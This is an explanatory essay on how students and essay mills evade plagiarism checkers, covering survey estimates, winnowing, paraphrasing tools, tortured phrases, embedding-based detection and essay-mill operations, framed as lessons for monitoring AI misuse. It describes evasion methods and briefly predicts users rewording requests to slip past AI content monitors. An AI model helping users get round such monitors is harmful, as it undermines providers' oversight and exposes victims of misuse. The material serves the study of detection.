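# How essay mills evaded plagiarism checkers, and what it tells us about monitoring AI misuse

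## Contract cheating, plagiarism checkers and AI content monitors

Contract cheating means having someone else produce assessed work, usually for pay, and submitting it as one's own. The work may come from a friend, a freelancer or an essay mill, a business that sells academic work written to order. Universities began in about 2000 to run student work through software that checks for copied text, and students and their suppliers have since found ways around each new check. Companies that offer AI models now scan users' requests for fraud, malicious software and other forbidden uses, and some users try to evade the scans. Universities have dealt with evasion for about 25 years, and researchers have measured parts of it, so their experience may hold lessons for monitoring AI misuse.

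### The parties and the monitors

Contract cheating involves a student who wants a mark, a supplier who wants a fee, and a university that wants the mark to reflect what the student learned. A false mark may later harm other people. In *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating*, the psychologist Guy Curtis gives the example of a nurse who had someone else write the assignment on measuring doses of medicine.

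AI misuse also has three parties: a user, a provider that runs the model, and often a victim, such as someone who receives a fraudulent email that the model helped write. These roles match those in contract cheating only loosely. An essay mill profits from the cheating and has reason to hide it, whereas an AI provider both supplies the help and polices it. The provider also sees the request, the answer and the account's other requests, while a university normally sees only the finished essay.

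A content monitor is an automated system that an AI provider runs to check requests and answers for forbidden uses. Typically, a separate program scores how likely each request is to break the rules. This program is often a smaller AI model trained on examples of permitted and forbidden exchanges. If the score passes a threshold the provider has chosen, the monitor can block the answer, or let it through and queue the exchange for a human reviewer. Some monitors also score the answer, since an innocent-looking request can lead to a harmful one.

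The university's similarity checker has the easier task of comparing a submission with a store of known texts. It reports matching passages and a similarity score, which is the share of the submission that matched. The score does not depend on what the submission means or who wrote it.

### From essay banks to ChatGPT

Students were sharing and buying essays long before plagiarism checkers existed. American fraternities kept files of old term papers for members to reuse, and ghostwriters advertised on campuses as early as the 1950s. Essay banks later appeared on the web, offering the same prewritten papers to anyone. One of them, School Sucks, opened in the summer of 1996 and had drawn almost 1.6 million visits by the time Barrie and Presti (2000) wrote about it in *Digital plagiarism*.

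John Barrie had come to believe that 15% to 30% of the 123 students in one university course had plagiarised in some form, according to *Historicizing the Rise of Turnitin.com*. He also had a commercial interest in the subject, since in April 1999 his company launched Plagiarism.org, the forerunner of the checker Turnitin. The new services copied thousands of essays from the free cheat sites into their own databases and looked for word-for-word matches, and some also kept every essay that students submitted (Education Week, 2000). This was a good design against essay banks, which supply the same text to many students, because once a copy is in the database, every later use of it produces a match. A bespoke essay is newly written for one customer, so there is no earlier copy to find.

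Clarke and Lancaster (2006) gave contract cheating its name in *Eliminating The Successor To Plagiarism?*. They monitored RentACoder, a site where people posted programming jobs and contractors bid for them, and classed 12.3% of the bid requests as contract cheating. Of the 236 customers they identified, only 8.1% had posted a single request, and over half had posted between two and seven. Some of the activity appeared to come from agencies working as subcontractors, which puts another layer between the student and anyone trying to trace the work. The study showed that there was a market with repeat customers, but the 12.3% is a share of requests on one programming site and doesn't measure how many students cheat.

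The wider public noticed contract cheating later, when Australian newspapers exposed a site called MyMaster in late 2014. Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, asked 17 institutions to account for themselves, according to its guidance in the *Good Practice Note* (2026). Such scandals involved thousands of students, but Curtis estimates that they involved fewer than 0.2% of those enrolled at even the worst-affected universities.

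OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Students seeking essays on Twitter had been willing to pay an average of $33.32 per 1,000 words, but Gorichanaz (2023) observed in *Accused* that ChatGPT made contract cheating near-instantaneous and free. The first widely publicised AI detector, software that estimates whether an AI model wrote a text, appeared about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, whereas Plagiarism.org had appeared nearly three years after School Sucks. Turnitin released its own AI detector in April 2023.

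### How common it is

The best-known estimate is that 3.5% of students have engaged in contract cheating. It comes from a small meta-analysis by Curtis and Joseph Clare, *How prevalent is contract cheating* (2017), in which rates ranged from 0.3% to 7.9% across samples. Of the students who admitted it, 62.5% had done it more than once. Philip Newton's 2018 review, which Gorichanaz summarises, covered studies going back to 1978 and found almost the same average, 3.52%, but the figure for samples from 2014 onwards was 15.7%.

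Some of this apparent rapid growth may be real, but part of it may reflect a change in who answered the surveys. Most of the larger surveys took place in North America, while many of the recent samples with high rates came from elsewhere. Students in the later samples also admitted to more cheating of every kind.

Estimates also differ because researchers ask different questions. Clarke and Lancaster's definition required payment. Two later surveys, each of more than 10,000 students, also counted assignments from file-sharing sites and help from friends and family, and TEQSA puts their results at between 7% and 12%. A student whose sister wrote the essay would count as a contract cheat in these surveys, but not in one that asked only about buying. *Why students do not engage in contract cheating* (Rundle, Curtis and Clare, 2023) gives a range of 3% to 11%, which is probably as precise as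 an estimate should be without first settling on a definition.

People also under-report bad behaviour, even in anonymous surveys. Curtis suggests that they may doubt the anonymity, that they may not want to admit the behaviour to themselves, and that they gain nothing by telling the truth. *Moving beyond self-reports to estimate the prevalence of commercial contract cheating* (Curtis, McNeill and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 4,098 students at twelve Australian institutions and tried to give half of them a reason to be honest by promising a larger donation to a charity of their choice if their answers were more truthful.

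They scored truthfulness with the Bayesian truth serum, a method developed by the economist Drazen Prelec. As Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* explains, it rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. The reasoning is that someone who has bought an essay will expect more buyers than other students do, and will therefore see the honest answer as the one most likely to be more common than predicted.

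With the incentive, 2.46 times as many students admitted to submitting ghostwritten work. The researchers then combined the admissions with students' guesses about how many others cheat and how many cheats would admit it. They estimated that 7.9% of students buy and submit assignments and that 11.4% submit prewritten work from commercial file-sharing sites. The multiplier of 2.46 is the firmer result because it compares two groups who answered the same question. The percentages depend on students' beliefs about each other, which could be wrong. The larger percentage is for prewritten work, which a similarity checker can catch if it holds a copy.

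These data predate ChatGPT, and TEQSA was still relying on them in May 2026. Newer surveys mostly ask about AI instead. *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) used a list experiment, another way to let people confess safely. One group of students sees six harmless statements, such as one about wearing glasses, and reports only how many are true. A second group sees the same six plus a statement about having used AI to cheat in the past year. No individual answer shows whether a student cheated, but the difference between the two averages shows the group's rate. If the averages were 2.50 and 2.72, about 22% of the second group must have counted the extra statement.

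When asked directly, 8.9% of Newton's respondents said they had cheated with AI, while the list experiment gave an estimate of 21.9%. A similar study in Vietnam found 9.6% with direct questions and 23.7% with a list experiment. Direct questions very likely undercount cheating, but the size of the undercount is uncertain because list estimates are noisy. Newton's has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 35%.

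A much larger American study appeared in *Science* in May 2026, using data from spring 2024. Its lead researcher, Igor Chirikov, discussed it in an interview with Maya Kapoor of UC Berkeley. The study surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. It also used an indirect method, and found that at least 9% of those who used AI had used it to cheat. About two-thirds of respondents used AI, so this is around 6% of all respondents. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Chirikov calls the numbers conservative, partly because AI use has grown since and partly because students could report only what they recognised as forbidden. The most recent survey, from Edinburgh Napier University, asked more than 6,000 students in the UK. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that 5.2% of habitual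 users admitted using AI always or most of the time when they knew they were not permitted to. That figure leaves out occasional offenders, so it cannot be compared with the others.

In Newton's survey, another 9.4% of students, when asked directly, said they had used AI but did not know whether it was cheating. One student who had AI turn research notes into a first draft called that cheating, but another who used it to paraphrase an essay did not. Students who pay a stranger for an essay are unlikely to be this unsure, which is one reason not to treat the AI figures as a continuation of the older series.

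### Measuring a monitor

How far anyone can trust a flag depends partly on how common cheating is. A monitor's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent cases that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is the share of all cases that are violations. Predictive value is the chance that a flagged case is a real violation, and it depends on the other three.

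Suppose a hypothetical monitor for bought essays, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, checks 10,000 essays. The assumed base rate is 3.5%, the figure that Curtis and Clare offered to people designing detection methods.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought essays | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| Students' own essays | 193 | 9,457 | 9,650 |
| Total | 473 | 9,527 | 10,000 |

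Of the monitor's 473 flags, 280 are correct, a predictive value of 59%. About two in five flagged students are innocent, even though the monitor wrongly flags only about 2% of honest essays.

Even this is generous, because the 3.5% is a share of students, while a monitor checks individual essays. Suppose that 8% of students cheat and that each buys two of the thirty assignments in a degree. Then about one essay in 200 is bought. With the same monitor, 10,000 essays yield 40 correct flags and 199 false ones, a predictive value of 17%. An AI provider may get even worse results. If one request in 10,000 breaks the rules, a monitor this accurate would flag roughly 250 innocent requests for every real violation it caught. The one in 10,000 is only an illustration, but the same arithmetic applies to any monitor that looks for something rare.

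The actual sensitivity at universities is far below 80%. Curtis estimates that over 95% of students who submit someone else's work are not caught, which implies a sensitivity below 5% for checkers, markers and investigators combined.

### When a pattern carries over

Resemblances between students who evade plagiarism checkers and people who evade AI monitors are easy to find but prove little on their own. A stricter test is whether the same feature of a monitor produces the same response from the people being monitored. A similarity checker can only find text that matches something in its database, so one way to evade it is to submit text that has no original there. If an AI provider screened requests against a list of known bad ones, we would expect people to evade it by wording their requests in new ways. This prediction would not apply to a monitor that used no such list, however much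 the users resembled cheating students.

Ghostwriters were selling original essays half a century before Turnitin, so the existence of bespoke essays alone does not show that essay mills offer them in response to plagiarism checkers. Better evidence would be a rise in bespoke work after checkers arrived, or more of it at universities that use checkers than at those that do not.

Some survey evidence counts against a simple account of displacement, meaning a shift of forbidden activity to another method, supplier or place when one is closed. In a post for the International Center for Academic Integrity, Curtis points out that over 20% of the students in the 2017 meta-analysis admitted to plagiarism, which text-matching software would easily detect, while 3.5% admitted to contract cheating, which it would miss. If students simply switched to methods the software can't detect, we would expect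 contract cheating to be more common than plagiarism. TEQSA also reports that plagiarism in Australia has fallen steadily over two decades, and credits both better teaching and text-matching software. Perhaps most of the students who stopped copying began to write their own essays. Some may have begun to buy them, but surveys that miss half or more of the buyers can't reliably show how many.

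## How similarity checkers work and what rewording does to them

After universities adopted similarity checkers, students could still copy an existing text instead of buying an essay if they reworded it, either by hand or with a paraphrasing tool (software that rewords a text while trying to keep its meaning). Rewording is effective because most checkers look for identical strings of text, and even light changes break many of those strings.

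### From text to similarity score

The companies that sell similarity checkers keep the details of their matching software secret, but computer scientists have published methods that do the same job. One is winnowing, which Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken described in *Winnowing* (2003). It became the core of MOSS, a service that has run since 1997 and mainly compares students' programming assignments.

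Comparing each new essay with every stored text in full would take too long, so winnowing reduces each text to a short list of numbers and compares the lists. It first removes spaces and punctuation and converts capitals to lowercase, so that trivial differences don't matter. It then splits the text into overlapping runs of a fixed length, k. Schleimer and colleagues count k in characters, but the method also works with words. A formula turns each run into a number, called a hash. Identical runs always have the same hash, and different runs almost never share one.

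A text has almost as many runs as characters, so a full list of hashes would take up more space than the text, and the program has to keep only some of them. Keeping every fiftieth hash works badly because one extra letter at the start of a copied text shifts all the positions, and the copy no longer matches. Keeping every hash divisible by 50 avoids this problem, but long stretches of text can contain no such hash. Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters on the web where this happened.

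Winnowing keeps the smallest hash in a window of w neighbouring hashes, then moves the window along by one and repeats. If two hashes tie for smallest, it keeps the one further right. The choice depends only on what is inside the window, so two copies of a passage yield the same selection wherever they appear. Any shared run of at least t = w + k − 1 characters, where k is the length of each hashed sequence, fills a whole window, so both texts keep the same hash from it and the match is guaranteed to be found. The method never reports a match shorter than k, because it doesn't hash anything shorter. It may or may not find matches of lengths in between.

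Schleimer and colleagues illustrate this with a line from a 1963 pop song, "A do run run run, a do run run". Without spaces and punctuation it has 21 letters, which form 17 overlapping runs of five. Suppose that each run has the hash shown after it:

adoru 77, dorun 74, orunr 42, runru 17, unrun 98, nrunr 50, runru 17, unrun 98, nruna 8, runad 88, unado 67, nador 39, adoru 77, dorun 74, orunr 42, runru 17, unrun 98

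With a window of four, the first window holds 77, 74, 42 and 17, and the program keeps 17. The next two windows contain the same 17, so they add nothing. The fourth window holds two 17s, and the program keeps the second. By the end it has kept five of the seventeen hashes as the text's fingerprints: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17.

Here t is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8. A second text that contains "do run run" shares eight letters with the song, and the four runs in those letters have the hashes 74, 42, 17 and 98. The program keeps 17, looks it up and finds the song. If the second text has "do ran ran" instead, six of the eight letters are still the same, but its runs are doran, oranr, ranra and anran. None of these occurs in the song, so there is no match.

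On 500,000 web pages, with k at 50 and w at 100, winnowing stored only 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes, or about 2%. In theory, the share should be 2/(w + 1). This is because each time the window moves, the old and new windows together cover w + 1 hashes, and the program records a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these is at either end.

The checker's index records the text and position each fingerprint came from. The checker looks up a submission's fingerprints, groups the matches by source, and joins matches that follow each other in both texts into longer passages. The similarity score is the share of the submission inside these passages. Lecturers can set MOSS to ignore material they handed out, since every student is expected to reuse it.

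The method has a very good record on exact copying. After several years of running MOSS, Schleimer and colleagues had received no reports of false matches caused by two different stretches of text sharing a hash. They traced every missed match they knew of to a programming error or a user's misunderstanding. But the method's guarantee covers only text that is identical in both documents.

### Why changing a few words is enough

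Suppose a checker looks for shared runs of k words, and a student changes each word of a copied text independently with probability p. A run still matches only if none of its words change, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. With runs of eight words, 43% still match if the student changes one word in ten, and 10% if the student changes one in four.

The similarity score falls more slowly than this, because runs overlap and a word still counts as matched if any run containing it survives. Under the same assumptions, the probability that a word lies in a surviving run is (1 − p)^k × (1 + (k − 1)p). The table gives both figures for runs of eight words.

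| Words changed | Runs that survive | Words still matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 90% |
| 10% | 43% | 73% |
| 25% | 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 2% |

A student who changes one word in twenty hides very little of the copying, but one who changes half the words hides almost all of it. Shorter runs would survive more often, with 42% of three-word runs remaining even if the student changed a quarter of the words. But a checker can't solve the problem just by looking for shorter runs, because honest writers also share many three-word phrases. Schleimer and colleagues saw a sharp threshold for every kind of document they tried in MOSS. At a certain run length k, nearly all matches came from copying, but at a slightly smaller k, many obvious false matches appeared.

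The formula assumes that changes are spread evenly across the text, which isn't always true. A student who rewrites one paragraph in four from scratch also changes about a quarter of the words, but the other three paragraphs still match in full. Paraphrasing tools change words throughout the text, which is close to the worst case for the checker.

One experiment comes close to the formula's bottom row. Rogerson and McCarthy (2017), in *Using Internet based paraphrasing tools*, took a 153-word paragraph from an article they had published and put it through the first two free tools in a Google search. Turnitin matched 100% of the original paragraph and 0% of either reworded version. One version kept half of the original words and the other kept 30%. When half the words change, the formula predicts that on average fewer than one eight-word run will survive in a paragraph of this length, so a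 score of zero is unsurprising. Anyone comparing the texts side by side could see the resemblance, but a marker would first have to know which article to check.

Rogerson and McCarthy also tested three entries from the article's reference list. Turnitin still matched 72% after one tool and 47% after the other, since the tools had barely changed the long strings of numbers and web addresses. They did change some names, including an author called Crisp, whom one tool renamed "Fresh".

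The previous test used one paragraph and two tools, and other tools reduce matches less. *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2021) tested ten documents reworded by one program and by two settings of another. Turnitin had matched almost all of the unaltered text from Wikipedia. After rewording, its average match was 31% for the first program, and 74% and 50% for the two settings of the second. PlagScan, a German checker, matched only 1%, 19% and 3%, respectively. Both checkers did best on the same version, which probably had the fewest altered words. Their results on identical texts differed widely, which suggests that they use different matching rules. Turnitin may tolerate some changed words within a match.

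### Fifteen checkers compared

A much larger test included text reworded by people. For *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection*, Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020) contacted 63 vendors and tested 15 systems on documents in eight languages, including English, Spanish, Latvian and Turkish. For each language, they took text from Wikipedia and other public sources. They left some of it unchanged, replaced words with synonyms in some, and paraphrased the rest by hand. They also translated texts, mostly from English.

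Two or three of the researchers read each report and gave it 0 to 5 points for how much of the copied material the system had found. Five points meant all or almost all, three meant more than half, and zero meant one sentence or less. They did not rely on the systems' own similarity scores because they considered them potentially misleading. The table shows the average points for Turnitin and for Urkund, a Swedish system that did well in most parts of the test.

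| | Copied | Synonyms | Paraphrased by hand | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin, all sources | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Urkund, all sources | 3.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Turnitin, Wikipedia only | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 | – |
| Urkund, Wikipedia only | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 | – |

The Wikipedia rows show that both systems found nearly everything copied unchanged from that site. Their lower average scores for plain copying across all sources largely reflect texts missing from their databases. Copying from a missing source helps a copier as much as careful rewording does. For example, none of the 15 systems found a Slovak paper from an open-access journal, and only one found a Czech student thesis that anyone could download from a university's website.

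The Wikipedia rows therefore give the better measure of what rewording does. Replacing words with synonyms lowered Turnitin's score by 0.7 points and Urkund's by 0.4, far less than the collapse Rogerson and McCarthy saw. This is probably because a person replacing words by hand changes fewer of them than a program does. Paraphrasing by hand lowered Turnitin's score by almost three points and Urkund's by more than two. But it takes much more work, and a student who can restate every sentence of a source must at least understand it.

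Nearly every system failed to detect translated text. Turnitin scored 0.3 and Urkund 0.5, and most of the others scored no higher. When a report showed a match, it was usually in the reference list, where titles and names had stayed in the original language. Some systems also matched Czech text that the team had translated from Slovak, but only because the two languages share many words.

The test also included documents made from several sources, since students often combine sources in an essay. The researchers took paragraphs of about 100 words from five texts and arranged them in the order ABCDE, five times over. One version was a straight copy, one had synonyms and one was a paraphrase. Using several sources made detection no harder for many systems. Turnitin scored 2.5 on both single-source and multi-source documents, and Urkund's score rose from 2.7 to 3.1. The researchers suggest that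 a checker is likely to find at least something when any of five sources could be in its database. However, each paragraph was long enough to contain many complete runs of words, and a text that mixed its sources sentence by sentence might give a different result.

Turnitin would probably do better on essays copied from subscription journals than these scores suggest. Another vendor had complained about Turnitin's exclusive access to publishers' databases, and the researchers deliberately left such sources out. All the systems may also have improved since the test ended in November 2019.

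Some students try to hide copied text from the software while keeping it readable for people. They swap in look-alike letters from other alphabets, insert invisible characters or store the text as an image. Vendors have added countermeasures. Unicheck, for example, advertises that it detects look-alike letters.

### The traces that rewording leaves

A paraphrasing tool that changes enough words to avoid a match can also garble the text. Rogerson and McCarthy learned of these tools when a student casually asked about a classmate's part of a group assignment. They realized that such a tool might explain why another student, in an earlier submission on employee performance reviews, had written about "worker execution audits". When Rogerson and McCarthy typed "employee performance reviews" into a tool, it returned "representative execution surveys".

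*Paraphrasing tools, language translation tools and plagiarism* (Prentice and Kinden, 2018) reports similar wording in nearly 10% of the work submitted for one health sciences assignment in Australia. The essays presented the same information in the same order, but Turnitin gave some of them a similarity score of 0%. One student had copied a description of a CAT scan from Wikipedia and misspelled "angles" as "angels". In another student's essay, the scanner took its images from various "Blessed Messengers", which revealed the connection because a paraphrasing tool had apparently replaced "angels" with a synonym.

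The lecturers had at first suspected that students were writing in their own language and using Google Translate, which many universities would treat more leniently. To test this, they put the assignment's case study through six free paraphrasing tools, and also used Google Translate to translate it into six languages and back into English. The paraphrasing tools produced 73 substitutes for the text's 21 standard medical terms, and Google Translate produced seven. A missing technical term is therefore a fairly good sign of a paraphrasing tool, although Prentice and Kinden call the study exploratory and used only one text.

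Web marketers used these tools before students did. They wanted many versions of the same page to link to their sites, but Google penalised duplicates, so programmers built software to produce versions different enough to escape a text matcher. The tools look up each word in a dictionary of synonyms and choose a substitute, even if the word is a technical term. The choice varies, so one essay can yield many versions that match neither the original nor each other. This would explain how a group of students could share an essay without Turnitin connecting all of them. Some of the free tools also advertise paid rewriting, and Prentice and Kinden suspect that the poor output is deliberate.

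The synonym dictionary also offers a way to trace the source. Prentice and Kinden describe DSpin, a system that a group of computer scientists built in 2014. DSpin obtains a tool's dictionary and compares texts using only the words that aren't in it, because the tool can't change those words. Unchanged references can help a marker in the same way, and Foltýnek and colleagues recommend that lecturers pay attention to them when they suspect a text has been translated.

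Journals have the same problem as universities. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) gave that name to odd expressions that replace established scientific terms. They found "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "flag to clamor" for signal to noise, and "underground creepy crawly" for ant in "ant colony". In May 2021 they searched for papers containing any of 30 such phrases, and the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021.

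One of the journal's papers, on nursing after heart valve surgery, contained a garbled description of a water leak detector. Cabanac and colleagues traced the passage and its diagram to an electronics website. They found free rewriting websites that produced text full of tortured phrases, and they believe some researchers padded their papers with such text. They had no direct proof of how the phrases arose, and also considered machine translation and text generation as possible causes.

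Tortured phrases are easy to search for once someone has listed them. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues report that a public screening service now searches a database of about 130 million articles for more than 7,000 suspect expressions. Problematic Preprint Screener's *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature* explains that the service relies on readers to report new phrases and offers its list to publishers who want to check incoming manuscripts. The service misses phrases that nobody has reported yet.

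Researchers have tried to find new tortured phrases automatically. In *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024), the best method used a language model to spot words that were improbable in their context. It found 87% of the tortured phrases, but 39% of the phrases it flagged were legitimate. An expert still has to check the results, partly because some phrases are tortured only in certain papers. In computer science, "enormous information" is a mistake for "big data", but it may be normal elsewhere.

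All of this depends on the rewording tools being clumsy, and language models reword text far more smoothly. *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2022) compares how well people and software recognised reworded text. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing scores about 50. People scored between 79 and 85 on text reworded by an older paraphrasing program. On text reworded by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, they scored between 51 and 56, and the PlagScan software scored about 50. Readers had been a useful second check on texts that the software missed, but by 2022 they did little better than guessing when a language model had done the rewording.

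### Matching by meaning

A checker could avoid the problem of changed words by comparing what passages mean. Of the 15 systems that Foltýnek and colleagues tested, only Akademia, a small system from Kosovo, did this. It scored 2.1 on copied text and 1.1 on translated text, while Turnitin scored 2.8 on copied text but only 0.3 on translated text. Akademia might have scored higher with a larger database.

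Newer systems use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent passages. The model is trained to give passages with similar meanings similar lists. The checker compares two lists, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, and reports a match when the result passes a threshold. A reworded sentence should get a list similar to its source's even if the two share few words. The threshold is hard to set because lowering it catches more reworded text but also flags more passages written independently about the same thing.

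Researchers have measured this at PAN, a series of competitions in which teams test their methods on the same data. For the 2025 competition, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues took pairs of scientific papers on similar topics and replaced paragraphs in one with paragraphs from the other that a language model had reworded (*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, 2025). About three in ten of the 7,904 test pairs contained no plagiarism. In many of these, a model had reworded some of the paper's own paragraphs, so a method that only recognised AI writing would do badly.

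Greiner-Petter and colleagues compared a word-matching program from PAN's 2012 competition with several models that match by meaning, and also ran them all on older data. The table shows how much of the plagiarised text each one found, and how much of the text it flagged was plagiarised. Linq is an embedding model built for searching text, and Qwen2 is a general language model.

| | 2025 data: found | 2025 data: correct flags | Older data: found | Older data: correct flags |
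|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 8% | 59% | 35% | 99% |
| Linq | 82% | 58% | 45% | 71% |
| Qwen2 | 57% | 32% | 49% | 4% |

On the 2025 data, Linq found ten times as much plagiarism as word matching did, and its flags were about as reliable. On the older data, almost everything that word matching flagged was plagiarized, but 29% of the text that Linq flagged and 96% of what Qwen2 flagged was not. Part of this gap comes from the test setup. The researchers had chosen the thresholds using the 2025 data, and they compared whole paragraphs, although the older documents often contained shorter copied pieces. The word-matching program also had the advantage of data from its own year. Even so, a better setup seems unlikely to bring the share of correct flags from the meaning-based systems anywhere near 99%.

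The 58% for Linq is probably too optimistic for a university. About seven in ten of the test pairs contained plagiarism, and the base rate among real essays is far lower, so a larger share of the flags would be false. Students on one course also answer the same question from the same reading list, so many of their honest essays will make the same points. Two essays are unlikely to share twenty words in a row by chance, but two students could plausibly make a similar argument in different words by chance or because they heard the same lecture. False flags matter because universities often use a checker's report as evidence in disciplinary cases, as Foltýnek and colleagues point out.

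The organisers decided that the 2025 test had been too easy. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes it as unrealistic and notes that simple embedding comparisons could find the replaced paragraphs. For the next competition, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues imagined someone who wants a publishable paper with as little effort as possible (*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, 2026). They had language models merge two, three or four existing papers into a new one. The teams received 200 of these papers and had to find their sources among 100,000 articles.

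The best system searched for each sentence of the suspicious paper twice, once by words and once by meaning, and added up the results. On average, its ten highest-ranked articles included 85% of the true sources, and its hundred highest included 96%. The top-ranked article was a true source for at least 95% of the papers.

Word matching contributed more to this than one might expect. When one team searched only by meaning, 43% of the sources appeared in its top ten results, and adding a search by words raised that to 61%. Another team used words alone and found 63%. These word searches use BM25, a standard formula that counts the words two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones, so they don't need unbroken runs of matching words. If a model changes a quarter of the words in a text, only 10% of eight-word runs survive, but 75% of single words do, and technical vocabulary may survive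 more often than that. Greiner-Petter and colleagues also noticed that language models rarely alter numbers when they reword a text, so they built a simple baseline that looks for matching numbers, much as DSpin looks for other features that rewording leaves unchanged.

The results have two limitations. The organisers removed merged papers that were too generic to trace, so the remaining ones contained recognisable material from their sources, which a real cheat would have no reason to ensure. They also gave the teams only plagiarised papers. A system that always returns ten articles will do so for an honest paper too, and even for a paper with three sources, at least seven of the ten are wrong. An investigator can use such a list to choose which articles to check, but still has to read them and decide whether the author took anything from them.

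## Custom-written essays and checking before submission

A custom-written essay isn't copied from an earlier text, so a plagiarism checker has no match to find, whether it compares words or meaning. Better matching can't solve this, because the student's offence is claiming to have written someone else's essay, not copying text.

### Why there is nothing to match

Lisa Lines, a historian who has studied ghostwriting, explains in Capstone Editing's *Universities Fail to Deal with the Newest Form of Plagiarism* that a ghostwritten essay is an original piece of work, and the student commits plagiarism only by handing it in as their own. A similarity checker examines only the text, so it can't show whether the student wrote it.

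Suppose a checker flags 4% of honest essays, perhaps because they contain long quotations or standard phrases. If ghostwriters quote and cite in the same way as students, it will also flag 4% of custom-written essays. Among 10,000 essays, of which 350 are bought, it flags 14 bought essays and 386 honest ones. Bought essays make up 3.5% of those flagged, the same share as among all 10,000, so the university would do just as well by picking 400 essays at random. Changing the threshold would change how many essays the university investigates, but not the share of them that are bought.

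A checker still limits what an essay mill can sell. Turnitin compares each submission with every assignment ever submitted to it, according to Foltýnek and colleagues, so a mill that resells a custom essay risks a match between two of its customers. The mill therefore has to pay a writer for every order, and its costs rise almost in proportion to its sales.

### How an essay mill fills an order

A student who orders an essay sees only a small part of the business. In 2015, researchers began to trace essay-writing websites that shared internet addresses, and found three types. Students placed orders on more than 130 client sites, and freelancers signed up for work on more than 30 writer sites. The owners of four other sites, which the researchers called master sites, sold ready-made essay-mill businesses.

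A ready-made business consists of a writer site, which administrators also use to run the company, and one or more client sites that send orders to it. The sellers offered demos with public guest passwords, so the researchers could log in and see the administrators' screens.

The researchers also looked for signs of common ownership. During one week in December 2017, they found 37 client sites and 10 writer sites clustered around the same addresses. They started an order on each client site and stopped just before paying, to see who would receive the money. Many sites shared a PayPal account or a phone number with others, and those that did were probably run by the same firm. Separate sites let a firm present itself as a specialist in nursing essays, for example, or as a service for Australians. The researchers could not prove which writer site served which cluster, but there were clearly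 fewer companies than essay-mill websites. A customer who switches sites may therefore end up with the same firm.

Customers fill in an order form with the topic, subject, type of document, length, deadline, academic level, number of sources and referencing style. The price depends mainly on length, deadline and level, and some mills charge more for science and engineering. An administrator then checks that the order is genuine and detailed enough for a writer to work from. If it is, the administrator releases it for writers to claim or bid for. In one of the ready-made systems, writers earn silver, gold or platinum status through the quality of their work, and their status determines how many orders they can claim.

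An administrator checks the finished essay and can send it back for revision. If the writer is late or the work is poor, the administrator can give the order to someone else. Once the administrator approves the essay, the customer receives it and can accept it, request changes or open a dispute. Mills have a reason to be fairly careful, since they depend on returning customers and personal recommendations. One site owner and one former ghostwriter both said that the company and the writer split the fee evenly.

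Many mills also publish their open orders in a public feed, probably so that writers who work for several companies can see new jobs quickly. Students often paste the wording of their assignment into the order form, and it then appears in the feed. A lecturer who searches the web for that wording may find the order, even though text matching can't detect the finished essay. The feed rarely reveals who placed the order.

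Students can also avoid the mill's share of the fee by hiring a writer directly. For *Profiling the international academic ghost writers who are providing low-cost essays*, Lancaster (2018) searched Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell small jobs, for "write essay". He found 96 providers, most of them in Kenya, and calculated a price of US$31.73 per 1,000 words, less than traditional essay mills charge. Together, the providers had earned about $270,000 from essays, which at $31.73 per 1,000 words would pay for roughly 8.5 million words, or more than 4,000 2,000-word essays.

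### What the buyers received

To find out whether bought essays would pass, Lines (2016), in *Ghostwriters guaranteeing grades?*, ordered two history essays from each of 13 businesses, one at undergraduate and one at master's level. Each was to be 2,000 words on the end of the Second World War. Three academics marked all 26 essays, believing that students had written them. The table shows the results, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016).

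| | Undergraduate | Master's |
|---|---|---|
| Price in Australian dollars | 166–529 | 181–713 |
| Fail (49% or lower) | 2 | 6 |
| Pass (50–64%) | 7 | 3 |
| Credit (65–74%) | 3 | 2 |
| Distinction (75–84%) | 0 | 1 |
| High distinction (85% or higher) | 1 | 1 |
| Copying identified by Turnitin | 0 | 3 |

Turnitin flagged only three of the 26 essays, presumably because the ghostwriters had copied text instead of writing something original. A student who submitted one of those three would be accused of plagiarism, but the university might never learn that the essay was bought.

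The essays were not especially good. Lines had asked for standard quality, and her Capstone Editing article reports that 24 of the 26 contained referencing errors and only nine followed all her instructions. Some had title pages with unfilled prompts for the student's details, or file properties that named another author. In others, the writer had swapped words using a thesaurus, apparently to avoid text matching, and produced nonsensical sentences. An attentive marker could notice these problems. In a small study at Deakin University, markers identified about two-thirds of ghostwritten assignments, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Undetectable’ ghostwriters rumbled by markers* (2017).

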